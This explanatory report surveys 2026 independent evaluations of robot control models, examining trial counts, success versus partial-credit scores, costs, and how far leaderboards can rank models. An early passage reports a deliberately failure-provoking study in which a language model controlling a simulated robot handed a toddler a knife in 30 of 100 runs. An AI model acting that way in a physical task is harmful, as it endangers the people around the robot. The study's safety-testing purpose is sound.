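# How reliable are independent comparisons of robot models?

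## How robot models are tested, and by whom

A robot model is a program that decides how a robot moves, based on camera images, sensor readings and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Roboticists call any program that does this a *policy*, whether someone wrote it by hand or trained it on data. In 2026 several organisations that do not build robot models began testing them and publishing rankings, mostly using a handful of tasks with 10 to 20 attempts at each. How far anyone should trust those rankings depends partly on statistics and partly on practical matters, such as who decides whether a towel counts as folded and how many attempts the budget allows.

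### The models

Most of the models in these comparisons are either vision-language-action models or coding agents.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network, trained on robot data, that turns images and text directly into movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to 2023, when Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, turned a camera image and a text prompt into a string of numbers giving the gripper's position and rotation. Its largest version could output only one to three commands a second. Current VLAs include π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and MolmoAct 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. Before a test, a team often *fine-tunes* such a model, which means training it further on data from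 the test task or robot.

A *coding agent* is a general-purpose language model that controls a robot by writing and running code or calling movement commands. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, the language model could only break a job into steps ("obtain a rag"), and other software had to produce the movements. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions itself, although Williams notes that it pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next one.

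Both kinds of model need a *harness* to move anything. This is the software that feeds the model observations, gives it tools and carries out its commands. The model, its harness, any task-specific training and the robot together make up the *system*, and a system can contain both kinds of model. Anthropic has had language models supervise a VLA and judge its proposed actions. The pair did worse than the VLA alone, though the best supervisors closed most of the gap.

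A language model's performance on text may not predict how well it would control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful and harmless in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so that rate means little for ordinary use, but the difference between the written and robot results is still hard to dismiss.

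### One trial, from set-up to reset

A *trial*, also called an "episode" or "rollout", is one attempt at one task from a fresh start. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compares seven models on twelve tasks, describes unusually plainly how trials are run. The robots are SO-101 arms, which are cheap and largely 3D-printable. They stand in bays with cardboard walls, and each bay has three cameras.

In one task, the robot had to put a carton of eye drops on a shelf. For each trial, an operator placed the carton at a different spot within a fixed area. The model received the instruction, the camera views and the current positions of the joints and gripper. It returned target positions, the arm moved, and the model received new images. This loop continued until the carton was on the shelf or the operator stopped the trial. The operator then recorded the attempt as successful, suboptimal (the robot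 reached the goal but finished badly) or failed, and reset the scene. Each model had 30 trials on each task.

Judgement and accident can affect the results at nearly every step. The ArmnetBench team set no time limits, so the operator decided when to stop a struggling robot. Nobody recorded where the objects started. The carton and the velcro in the cable tasks wore down over weeks of handling, which may have made the tasks that used them easier or harder. The team also threw out two of its 2,520 trials because someone had reset the scene incorrectly. The paper lists all of these limitations itself, and there is no reason to think that other teams' trials run more cleanly.

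The usual summary is the *success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. A *progress score* gives partial credit for the steps it completed. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a robot must find a cup, grasp it, find the table and put the cup down there, with each step worth a quarter of the score. Model A completes all four steps in four trials out of ten and none in the other six. Model B completes the first three steps in all ten trials but drops the cup on the floor every time. Model A scores 40% on both measures, while Model B has a success rate of 0% and a progress score of 75%.

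| | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 0% | 75% |

Someone who wants the cup on the table should pick A, but a researcher deciding which model to develop further might well prefer B, which has one fault to fix. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* argues for partial credit because a robot that grasps the right object but misses the target has done more than one that never moved. Scoring only success or failure can also overstate how well a robot did. In one of NVIDIA's simulated tasks, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so, but it also put in an orange.

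### Why real trials are slow and costly

Hardware is the obvious expense, but it may not be the largest. An ArmnetBench bay costs about $359 with one arm and $477 with two. Hello Robot's Stretch, a wheeled household robot, cost around $25,000.

People also have to supervise the trials. Each ArmnetBench operator watched three bays at once and, by the team's own after-the-fact estimate, spent roughly ten seconds of active work on each trial. That comes to about seven hours of resetting and scoring for the whole benchmark, not counting the time spent watching, and these were small tabletop tasks with few objects to put back. Large language models also cost money to run. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a report from the data company Toloka, put the cost of running Astra on a real two-armed robot at about $5 a trial. At that price, testing one model on ten tasks with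 twenty trials each would cost $1,000 before wages.

Researchers have tried to run tests without a human operator, with partial success. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that spreading the work over many laboratories, or letting outsiders submit models to one central set of robots, yields more trials without reducing the labor per trial, because a person still has to be there. A system called AutoEval replaces the operator with a learned reset routine and automatic scoring. *From Rollout to Reset* describes a program that plans how to reset the scene from whatever state the tested model leaves it in. *ScaleEvals* (2026) skips the reset and has the robot keep handling the same five to seven objects, which acrylic barriers keep within reach. A bot messages the operator when an arm has hardware trouble.

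Most comparisons still use few trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes 20 to 30 real trials as typical for comparing manipulation models. The problem grows as the models improve. According to Paxton (2026), Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna told a workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a good signal takes so long to get once models are doing fairly well.

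The HomeRobot challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, shows how cost can limit the number of trials in a test. The robot had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home and move it to a named piece of furniture. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav et al., 2024) reports that 61 teams took part in the simulated phase, where a full evaluation ran to 250 trials. The top three teams advanced to a real apartment with a real Stretch robot, where each team's program got three trials: one with a cup, one with a toy animal and one with a toy lemon. The organisers halted a trial after three collisions with the furniture. The real-world phase took about ten hours.

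| Entry | Success in simulation | Success in the apartment | Partial success in the apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTeam (winner) | 10.8% | 1 of 3 | 100% |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 0 of 3 | 66.6% |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 0 of 3 | 33.3% |
| Organisers' hand-written baseline | 0.8% | 1 of 3 | 63.3% |
| Organisers' reinforcement-learning baseline | 0.0% | 2 of 3 | 86.7% |

The baselines are reference programs that the organisers supplied for comparison. One of them, which learned by trial and error in simulation, completed no tasks there in the final round but then did better in the apartment than the winning team. Yenamandra and colleagues write that the simulation results predicted the real ones, since UniTeam managed a successful run. That is a generous reading, because with three trials each, one failed trial changes a success rate by 33 percentage points, so the apartment results can hardly confirm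 or refute any ranking of the five systems.

The last column gives UniTeam 100% for partial success, which is higher than the organisers' definition should allow. They define partial success by four steps, the last of which is full success, so UniTeam, which fully succeeded in one of three trials, should average at most 83%. The organisers seem to have counted differently on the real robot, which is a reason not to compare progress scores without knowing the marking scheme.

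### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models. They have the most robots and the most patience for testing, but they also have a stake in the results. NVIDIA, for example, builds robot models and runs RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 pick-and-place tasks. Chris Paxton, one of the HomeRobot organisers, surveyed robot leaderboards in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, in the newsletter It Can Think!, and found NVIDIA's newest model ranked first on RoboLab. This did not surprise Paxton, who still called in-house testing "in many ways the gold standard" because nobody outside can submit a doctored run. However, in-house testing covers few models.

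Academic benchmark teams write a protocol, run several existing models through it and publish a paper. ArmnetBench and *RoboDojo* (2026) both work this way. *RoboDojo* combines simulated tasks with real robots that outsiders can use remotely. Many such benchmarks add no models after publication, so they cover only the ones the researchers chose at the time. RoboArena, however, keeps adding models, which volunteers at different laboratories compare in pairs.

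The hosts of a challenge such as HomeRobot set a task and invite others to build systems for it. The hosts control the test environment, but entrants spend months preparing for that one task, so the results reflect their preparation as much as how well their methods work in general. Paxton called HomeRobot "a middling success".

A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation that tests robot models it did not build. This definition also covers many university teams, but the newcomers of 2026 test models as a business. They include Robocurve, whose profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator describes open-source tools and benchmarks for robots, and Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

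### Judging robots without a common test

Outsiders were judging robot models before these evaluators arrived. *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 report by Rivière and Denain for the research group Epoch AI, is among the best of that earlier work. It grades fourteen tasks, from connecting cables inside a computer to delivering food, on a scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment".

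They relied on publicly available evidence and conversations with roboticists. Their video of a robot putting earphones into their case ran at varying speeds, so they could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. For package sorting, they had a claimed accuracy of 95% and an hour of uncut footage from the company Figure. They singled out the footage because most demonstrations are short, edited clips. The figure for robots that handle boxes in warehouses (over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%) came from interviews. They found no official figures for underwater vehicles and inferred high reliability from years of commercial use. They described the reliability of most cooking robots as unclear. They also found that developers rarely showed a robot coping with new objects or places, and advised readers not to assume that it could.

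This kind of testing is a reasonable way to find out whether any robot can do a given job, but it is close to useless for deciding which of two models is better. On laundry, Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with t-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans, while Dyna reported 99.4% over a day of folding more than 850 napkins. Dyna's higher rate doesn't show that its model is better, because napkins are easier to fold. Rivière and Denain cited one large controlled comparison, with 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, but it came from the Toyota Research Institute, which develops robot models itself.

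### Three strengths of claim

A ranking of two models that have attempted the same tasks can support several conclusions, some much broader than others. Much of the disagreement over robot rankings comes from people confusing these conclusions.

The most modest claim a comparison can make is that *A beats B on these tasks with this robot*. In ArmnetBench, π0.5 succeeded in 47.6% of its 359 trials, and its predecessor π0 succeeded in 35.1% of the same number. That claim covers only those twelve tasks, those arms, the 50 demonstrations per task that each model trained on, and one team's setup. Even then it can be wrong, because the better score may be luck. Statisticians express that risk with a confidence interval, a range around each measured rate.

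A wider claim is that *A beats B on this kind of task*, such as tabletop handling or folding cloth, including with objects and scenes that nobody tested. This assumes that the tested tasks are representative of the untested ones. Results for two of the smaller models in ArmnetBench, ACT and Diffusion Policy, suggest how easily that assumption can fail. On the eight single-arm tasks, success rates were about 28% for ACT and 22% for Diffusion Policy. On the four tasks that needed two arms, they were 2.5% for ACT and 36% for Diffusion Policy. A ranking for "manipulation" based only on the single-arm tasks would have put the two models in the wrong order for two-arm tasks.

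The broadest claim is that *A is the more capable robot model in general*, across kinds of task, robots and harnesses. Casual readers tend to interpret leaderboards this way, whatever their makers intended. The ArmnetBench team explicitly declined to make this claim. Their leaderboard compares what each model did with the same 50 demonstrations per task and does not estimate the best each could do. Paxton compared the RoboLab, RoboArena and MolmoSpaces leaderboards, found no model that dominated all three, and concluded that "we still really don't know what is the best".

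## What independent evaluators have published

The new evaluators published their first results between March and November 2026, and most of them concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the headline percentages aren't comparable, because the evaluators counted different things and ran different numbers of trials. Some gave each model 10 or 20 trials per task, and one ran hundreds on a single task.

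### Robocurve's block and puzzle piece

Robocurve is a two-person start-up in San Francisco. Jay Chooi previously worked on tests of language models, including at the UK AI Security Institute, and Aris Zhu built robot software at Amazon. They give away their testing software, Inspect Robots, which connects VLAs and language models to a robot and fully logs each trial. In the launch text on Y Combinator's *Robocurve* page, they describe a pilot in which Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models, controlled YAM arms from the company I2RT. They write that Fable 5 completed simple tasks and sometimes outperformed the VLA MolmoAct 2. The text doesn't name the tasks or give trial counts, so readers can't tell how often Fable 5 did better or whether it did so by chance.

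Robocurve published a quantitative comparison of GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models on a pair of YAM arms within three days of Astra's release on 3 September. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how Astra controlled the arms. At each step, Astra received the current state of the arms and pictures from three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist. It responded with a position, an orientation and a gripper setting for each hand. Conventional software then calculated the joint movements needed to get there.

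*GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog, reports results for two tasks. In the first, the robot had to pick up a red block and put it in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 in 8 and the older Fable 5 in 1. In the second, the robot had to pick up a round puzzle piece by its knob and fit it into the matching recess. Astra and Fable 5.1 each succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. Astra usually gripped the knob and carried the piece to the right place, but then failed to line it up over the last few millimetres.

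The block results alone would suggest that Astra was far better, but the puzzle results showed no difference. Both tasks test real object-handling skills, and neither is obviously more typical.

Fable 5's single success also makes the pilot harder to interpret, because putting a block in a bowl is about as simple as manipulation tasks get. If Fable 5 could beat MolmoAct 2 at anything, MolmoAct 2 may have been doing very badly on those arms, or Robocurve may have changed the tasks or the harness between the two tests. Evidently, a model described as "sometimes outperforming" a VLA could still fail nearly every time at a simple task.

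Blanco reports two weaknesses in the September design. Robocurve ran Astra two days after the other models instead of alternating between them, so a nudged camera or a change in the light could have affected one model and not the others. The person scoring the trials also knew which model was controlling the arms. Neither weakness seems likely to explain the whole gap on the block task. Scorer bias can have little effect when a block is either in the bowl or not, and a nudged camera is very unlikely to have turned 19 successes into 8. But the same weaknesses would matter a great deal in a closer comparison, or in a task that requires judgment, such as deciding whether a shirt is flat enough.

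The tests also recorded time and cost. On the block task, Astra averaged 2.5 minutes and $0.94 a trial, against 6.8 minutes and $2.12 for Fable 5.1. Dividing cost by success rate widens the gap, to about $0.99 for each block placed in the bowl with Astra and $5.30 with Fable 5.1. On the puzzle, trials cost $1.36 with Astra and $2.18 with Fable 5.1, or about $13.60 and $21.80 per success.

Robocurve ran this test. 机器之心 names the company, and Williams's article on Astra links to its results page. Blanco calls the tester "OpenAI Robocurve", probably because Robocurve put the results on a part of its website whose address begins with "openai".

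### The 97% result and the pen

Robocurve later published comparisons involving the models Claude Opus 5.5 and Dream-1. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on a test using six of 18 tasks from *RoboDojo*, the academic benchmark that the original Astra had briefly led, as Williams noted. The model attempted each of the six tasks 20 times, for 120 trials in all. Robocurve then retired the test.

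One of the six tasks was to put the cap on a pen, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at that in 60% of its trials. The two figures cannot both be success rates. A 60% success rate over 20 trials means 12 successes and 8 failures. Suppose the model succeeded in every one of the 100 trials on the other five tasks. It would then have 112 successes in 120 trials:

112 ÷ 120 = 93.3%

To reach 97% after rounding, the model would have needed at least 116 successes in 120 trials, which allows at most four failures across all six tasks. It failed eight times on the pen alone, so its overall success rate could be at most about 93%, and any failure on another task would lower that further.

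The most natural explanation is that 97% is a progress score. It is possible to work out how much credit the failed pen trials would need. If the other five tasks all scored 100, the pen task would have to score 82 for the six to average 97:

(5 × 100 + 82) ÷ 6 = 97

The 12 successful trials account for 60 of those 82 points. The other 22 must come from the eight failed trials, which are 40% of the total, so those trials must average 55% of full credit, or a little under half if Robocurve rounded up from 96.5%. That is quite plausible, because a robot that picks up the pen and the cap but misses when it tries to join them has done most of the steps, and many marking schemes would give it at least half the credit. If the model lost points on any other task, the failed pen trials must have earned even more.

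The 97% from November should not be read as progress from the 19 of 20 (95%) in September, because the September figure counts completed tasks and the November figure almost certainly does not. Robocurve may have used partial credit, but the arithmetic does not prove it. The 60% might, for example, come from a different set of trials.

The choice between average score and success rate also affects how to interpret the retirement of Robocurve's six-task test. Evaluators retire a test when it reaches *saturation*, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. The test had reached saturation by average score, but the pen task had not by success rate, since the best model still failed it in two out of five trials. A later model that capped the pen every time would have raised the pen task's success rate by 40 percentage points but the test's average score by at most three.

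### The same model on harder tasks

XDOF, a robot-infrastructure company, published a very different number for GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Its test, Ember-0, has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials on each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. That is about 198 successes in 480 trials for the newer model and 94 for the older one.

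XDOF also uses YAM arms. It runs six stations at once and can complete all 480 trials in a day. Human annotators record the completed steps, missed grasps and collisions in each trial. The tasks include tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, finding a hidden marker pen, moving a potato crisp without breaking it, and pulling a towel to bring a soft toy within reach. Every earlier model had failed at two other tasks, tying a knot in a rope and spreading out a T-shirt. XDOF had recorded 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task without a success before GPT-6.2 Astra completed it.

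Cloth and rope are difficult for a slow model because they change shape with every touch. GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds to produce its next set of movements, down from 15 seconds for its predecessor, and the arms could not correct their movements during that time. The robot also had no sense of touch. Any success with a T-shirt is impressive under those conditions, but the model still failed in most of its trials.

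The improvement was also uneven. On picking up bread with tongs, the success rate rose from 10% to 90% (from 3 to 27 of 30 trials). Since each task counts for a sixteenth of the average, this task alone added five of the 21.6 points that the newer model gained. The other 16.6 points came from other tasks, which supports 量子位's description of the improvement as broad. XDOF itself expects that models may saturate Ember-0 soon.

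Toloka's October test on a real two-armed Trossen robot shows that a model's score can depend heavily on what the evaluators let it do. Toropov reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests when it worked directly from the camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When Astra could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of trials on the easier test. A second model, Jev, scored zero with the same menu.

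### PhAIL and the warehouse

Astra's evaluators mostly tested whether a model could do something at all. PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, is meant to measure how close robot models are to being worth their cost. Positronic, whose software runs the test, launched it in March 2026 with partners including Toloka and the cloud company Nebius. In the first version's only task, a Franka FR3 arm with a two-fingered gripper moves items one by one from one warehouse tote to another.

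PhAIL is in some ways the most careful of these tests. It gave each model hundreds of runs. The software picked the model at random each time, and the operator did not know which one was running. That removes both weaknesses in Robocurve's September comparison. A typical run involved eight items, with a limit of 30 seconds per item. The operator stopped the run early if the robot did something unsafe, such as pushing a tote off the table, and otherwise counted the items it had moved by the end.

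The main measures, which a warehouse manager would recognise, are items moved per hour and the average time before a person has to step in. PhAIL also reports completion, the share of items moved. Completion gives credit for partial progress, so a run in which the robot moves four items out of eight counts as 50%. The share of runs in which the robot emptied the tote would presumably be much lower.

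| | Items per hour | Completion | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, operating the robot remotely | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

The team trained all four models on PhAIL's own recordings of the task. ACT was trained only on those recordings, while the other three were existing VLAs that the team fine-tuned using published recipes.

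PhAIL's launch post emphasises that the best model works at 5% of human speed. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace a worker, but it is a harsh way to judge a model, because much of the gap comes from the arm and gripper. A person driving the same arm by remote control manages only a quarter of the speed of a person using their hands. π0.5 reaches about 19% of the remote operator's speed, which is still poor. Needing help every four minutes may be the bigger obstacle, since somebody would have to stand beside the robot all day.

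SmolVLA is far behind in last place, but π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 are less than one percentage point apart on completion, so the order at the top is unclear. PhAIL varied the position of the outside camera between runs, and sometimes one tote blocked the camera's view of the other. When that happened, GR00T's completion fell by 22 percentage points, while π0.5 was much less affected. The order of the top two could therefore depend on how often the team happened to put the camera where its view was blocked. A buyer who could guarantee a clear view might well prefer GR00T.

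PhAIL also found that the models did best with the objects for which it had collected the most training data. They moved 50.3% of the wooden spoons, with 340 minutes of recordings, but only 27.3% of the batteries, with 134. The team calculates a correlation of 0.96 between minutes of data and items moved per hour. However, the calculation uses only four kinds of object (the others were towels and scissors), and some objects are easier to pick up than others. It is plausible that more data improves performance, but PhAIL would have to vary the amount of data for a single object to establish this.

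### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis, known for benchmarking language models on text and code, also tests how well these models control robots as coding agents. Its robot tests leave out VLAs. The first, AA-Robotics v0.1, came out in October 2026 and had models control a physical robot arm in the company's laboratory. AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 followed on 25 November and used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

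The simulated test has ten tasks. For each one, a model first gets five practice trials in different scenes, during which it can write notes and code for itself. It keeps only those files. It then has ten scored trials, each in a scene with a new room, lighting and layout, and each starting from a fresh copy of the files. Details of the task also change, such as the melody it has to play or the height of the shelf. This is a sensible design for a coding agent, whose main advantage over a VLA is that it can learn about a robot by experimenting and writing things down. The score therefore measures both how well a model practises and how well it controls a body.

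GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored trials, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. The official ranking uses a progress score, on which they got 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 respectively. Since a full success earns 100 points, the unsuccessful trials must have averaged about 26 points for Astra, 25 for Fable and 22 for Sol. Partial credit left the order unchanged but narrowed Astra's lead over Fable from 18 points to 13.5.

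The results by task are more informative than the totals. In the walking task, every model got the robot to its goal in every trial without disturbing a package on the way. In the laundry task, no model got a single item from the chair into the washing machine. These two tasks therefore can't show which model succeeds more often. Loading the dishwasher has nearly the same problem, since only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 trials, which implies nine models at ten trials each.

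GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every trial of three other tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Together with walking, these account for 40 of its 61 successes. The other 21 came from the remaining six tasks. Astra never succeeded with the laundry and succeeded at most five times with the dishwasher, so it succeeded in between 16 and 21 of the 40 trials on the other four tasks, which were making a chess move that gives checkmate, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants.

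The total gives the dishwasher and abacus tasks equal weight, though a household buyer would probably care more about the dishwasher. Equal weighting is a defensible default, but it means that a robot that can play the piano but can't do the washing scores 61%.

### RoboColiseum and its near-namesake

RoboColiseum also tests models in simulation, on a larger scale. It opened to universities and companies on 14 August 2026 and had 78 tasks by October. 机器之心's *具身智能仿真「竞技场」RoboColiseum来了* (2026) reported at the launch that its results agreed nearly 90% with real robots. That figure could measure several things, such as how closely simulated scores track real ones or how often the same model comes first in both, and some would be more reassuring than others.

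The platform's October report compared four language models that can process images. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra 75.99, GPT-6.1 Sol 70.91 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 66.86. The Chinese outlet 新智元 called this an upset in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, although only 0.29 points separate Opus from Astra. Two policies built specifically for robots, Paimon and HiDream-O1-Embodied, scored slightly higher than any of the language models, at 77.54 and 76.92.

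All four language models used the same harness, Agent2Act, with the same starting scenes and instructions. The one exception was their reasoning level. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) reports that the testers set three of the models to high but Argon to medium, because it responded too slowly on high. This may partly explain why Argon came last. The specialised policies ran with their own software and training, so comparing them with the language models is less controlled than comparing the language models with each other.

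The two groups have nearly equal total scores but differ widely in what they can do. On general manipulation, which covers jobs such as pouring and opening doors, the language models scored between 38.79 and 46.70, while the specialised policies in the report scored between 63.20 and 66.13. Opus, Astra and Sol reached similar totals because they followed instructions and understood spatial relations better than any of those policies. The totals would therefore badly mislead a company choosing a model to open doors.

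Averages caused a similar problem in the tests of how models cope with disturbances. RoboColiseum varied the background and lighting, the camera position, the wording of the instruction, the robot's starting posture and the image quality. Sol beat Argon on the first four but had a lower overall score because it did so badly on image quality. When the testers dropped frames, blocked part of the lens and added noise, Sol's score for following instructions fell from 95.50 to about 18. Opus lost about 20 points in the same test, Argon 26 and Astra 32. Sol looks like a good cheap model only for robots whose cameras reliably produce clear images.

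The testers also removed parts of the harness to see what Astra depended on. With the full harness, Astra completed nine of ten tasks. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, it completed eight, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Removing depth information also reduced the total to eight. Because these totals differ by only one task, the extra decisions are better evidence than the success rates. In a separate test with four layouts of a block-fitting task, Astra completed all four with a record of its earlier actions and two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept trying to place it in much the same way.

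RoboColiseum's rankings change quickly. By 13 November, 网易's *刚刚，Fable 5.2登顶RoboColiseum新榜单* (2026) had reported that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on a new list.

*RoboColosseum*, despite the name, appears to be a separate project. It uses more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments and works with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) describes plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on robots from SO-101 arms to Unitree humanoids. The partners also intend to publish every trial, including the failures. If they do, outsiders will be able to recount the results, which is rarely possible now.

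RoboColosseum has started ranking models on SO-101 arms. It uses Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, in which a model gains points by beating others and more for beating a strong one. In November, Jiafei Duan, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached first place within a day, according to 量子位. Elo ratings show the order of the models and roughly how far apart they are, but they don't measure how often a model completes a task, so the top model could still usually fail, only slightly less badly than its rivals.

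### The counts side by side

The table leaves out Robocurve's pilot and the RoboColosseum ratings, which come without counts. All the dates are in 2026.

| Test | Tasks | Trials per task for each model | What the score counts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhAIL, March | 1 | Hundreds | Items moved | π0.5 48.5%; GR00T N1.6 47.7%; ACT 35.0%; SmolVLA 10.8% |
| Robocurve, September: block in bowl | 1 | 20 | Completed tasks | GPT-6 Astra 19; Fable 5.1 8; Fable 5 1 |
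| Robocurve, September: puzzle piece | 1 | 20 | Completed tasks | GPT-6 Astra 2; Fable 5.1 2 |
| RoboColiseum, October | From a pool of 78 | – | Combined score out of 100 | Opus 5.5 76.28; GPT-6 Astra 75.99; GPT-6.1 Sol 70.91; Gemini 4 Argon 66.86 |
| Robocurve, November | 6 | 20 | Probably partial credit | GPT-6.2 Astra 97% |
| XDOF's Ember-0, November | 16 | 30 | Completed tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra 41.2%; GPT-6 Astra 19.6% |
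| AA-Robotics-Sim, November | 10 | 10 | Completed tasks (the official ranking adds partial credit) | GPT-6.2 Astra 61 of 100; Fable 5.2 43; GPT-6.2 Sol 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97%, 41.2% and 61% in three evaluations within one month. Partial credit explains some of the spread, but probably not most of it. It added ten points to Astra's score in the simulated humanoid test, and even the strictest count of Robocurve's trials allows a success rate of up to 93.3%. The choice of tasks seems to matter more. Ember-0 includes tasks with knots and T-shirts, and the humanoid test includes a washing machine that no model managed to load. The robots and harnesses also differ, and these results are not enough to separate their effects from those of the tasks.

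The table is also a poor guide to whether language models have overtaken models built for robots. PhAIL tested no language models, while Artificial Analysis tested only language models. RoboColiseum tested both kinds in October, and two models built for robots came out narrowly ahead. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from several benchmarks into one index, ranked language models first and second by 23 November. The two rankings need not conflict, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by then, and a combined index can weight the same strengths differently.

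## Three views of what these results show

People who follow robot testing disagree about how much the 2026 results show. Some think small independent tests are already informative. Others think current comparisons can't rank models, and a third group thinks many small comparisons can rank them when combined. Some of these people would accept parts of the other views.

### Small independent tests are already informative

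Robocurve's founders write on Y Combinator's site that robots do karate kicks and bake bread in demo videos, but the companies that build them test their models in-house, so "no one actually knows how good anyone else is". Rivière and Denain similarly warn that performance on a task that looks solved in a demonstration may prove brittle in use.

Robocurve's results show why even 20 trials are much better than a video. In September, Claude Fable 5 put the red block in the bowl once in 20 attempts. A video of that attempt would have shown the robot succeeding, and viewers would not have known that the other 19 attempts failed. Twenty trials can't distinguish a 70% success rate from an 80% one, but they can easily identify a model that hardly ever succeeds.

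Independent tests also remove differences that make developers' figures impossible to compare. Physical Intelligence's laundry figures, for example, are for t-shirts, while Dyna's are for napkins. In an independent test, one team can run every model on the same arm with the same objects. Positronic's PhAIL goes further by also making the runs blind and randomised.

Another argument is that many gaps are too large to need careful statistics. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on the block task by 19 successes to 8. If five of Astra's successes had been flukes, it would still have led by 14 to 8. Some useful findings don't depend on which model ranks higher. In PhAIL, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 were both so much slower than a person that a warehouse manager would draw the same conclusion whichever was ahead.

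Artificial Analysis presents its humanoid results in a similar way, concluding that "some skills are already mature, while others are missing from every model". Ten trials per model are enough to support that kind of statement. A model that could do the laundry half the time would fail all ten trials only about once in a thousand tests, and every model failed all ten. All of a model's trials started from the same practice notes, so one bad note could have spoiled all ten, but it is unlikely that this happened to every model.

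Robocurve also insists on physical robots, because models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on hardware. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, an earlier post in Chris Paxton's newsletter, explains part of the difficulty with simulation. Someone who wants a real robot to stack blocks can buy some and put them in front of it, but simulating the task means getting the friction, masses and contacts right and writing code to check whether the blocks are stacked. The post concludes that real-world testing will always have a role. A few real trials may therefore be more useful than one would expect from so few, at least for learning about real robots.

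This is a good reason to run small tests but a weaker reason to rank models by them. The evaluators differ in how much they claim. Artificial Analysis calls its test a "research preview" and the simplest experiment it has designed for the purpose. Robocurve promises "reproducible benchmarks that anyone can trust" and says there are no well-run, standardised benchmarks in robotics. That claim is too strong, since RoboArena had been comparing models on real robots since 2025 and PhAIL had opened in March. Robocurve also writes that whoever builds the trusted measure of robot ability "becomes the reference everyone relies on", which gives it a commercial reason to want small tests taken seriously.

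### Present comparisons cannot rank models

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the sceptical view in *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 582 papers on VLAs published between 2023 and May 2026. They argue that a benchmark number supports a claim of progress only if the test can distinguish between the best models, the metric captures the ability that the researchers claim, the procedure allows comparison between papers, and the step from the test to real use is sound. They conclude that current practice fails on all four conditions.

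On the first condition, the trouble is that researchers keep using tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Three simulated test suites (LIBERO, SimplerEnv and CALVIN) account for over 70% of the papers that test in simulation. Several recent models score above 98% on LIBERO, so they are within two points of one another. Song and colleagues point out that a gap that small could come from the random seed or from which saved version of the model the team tested.

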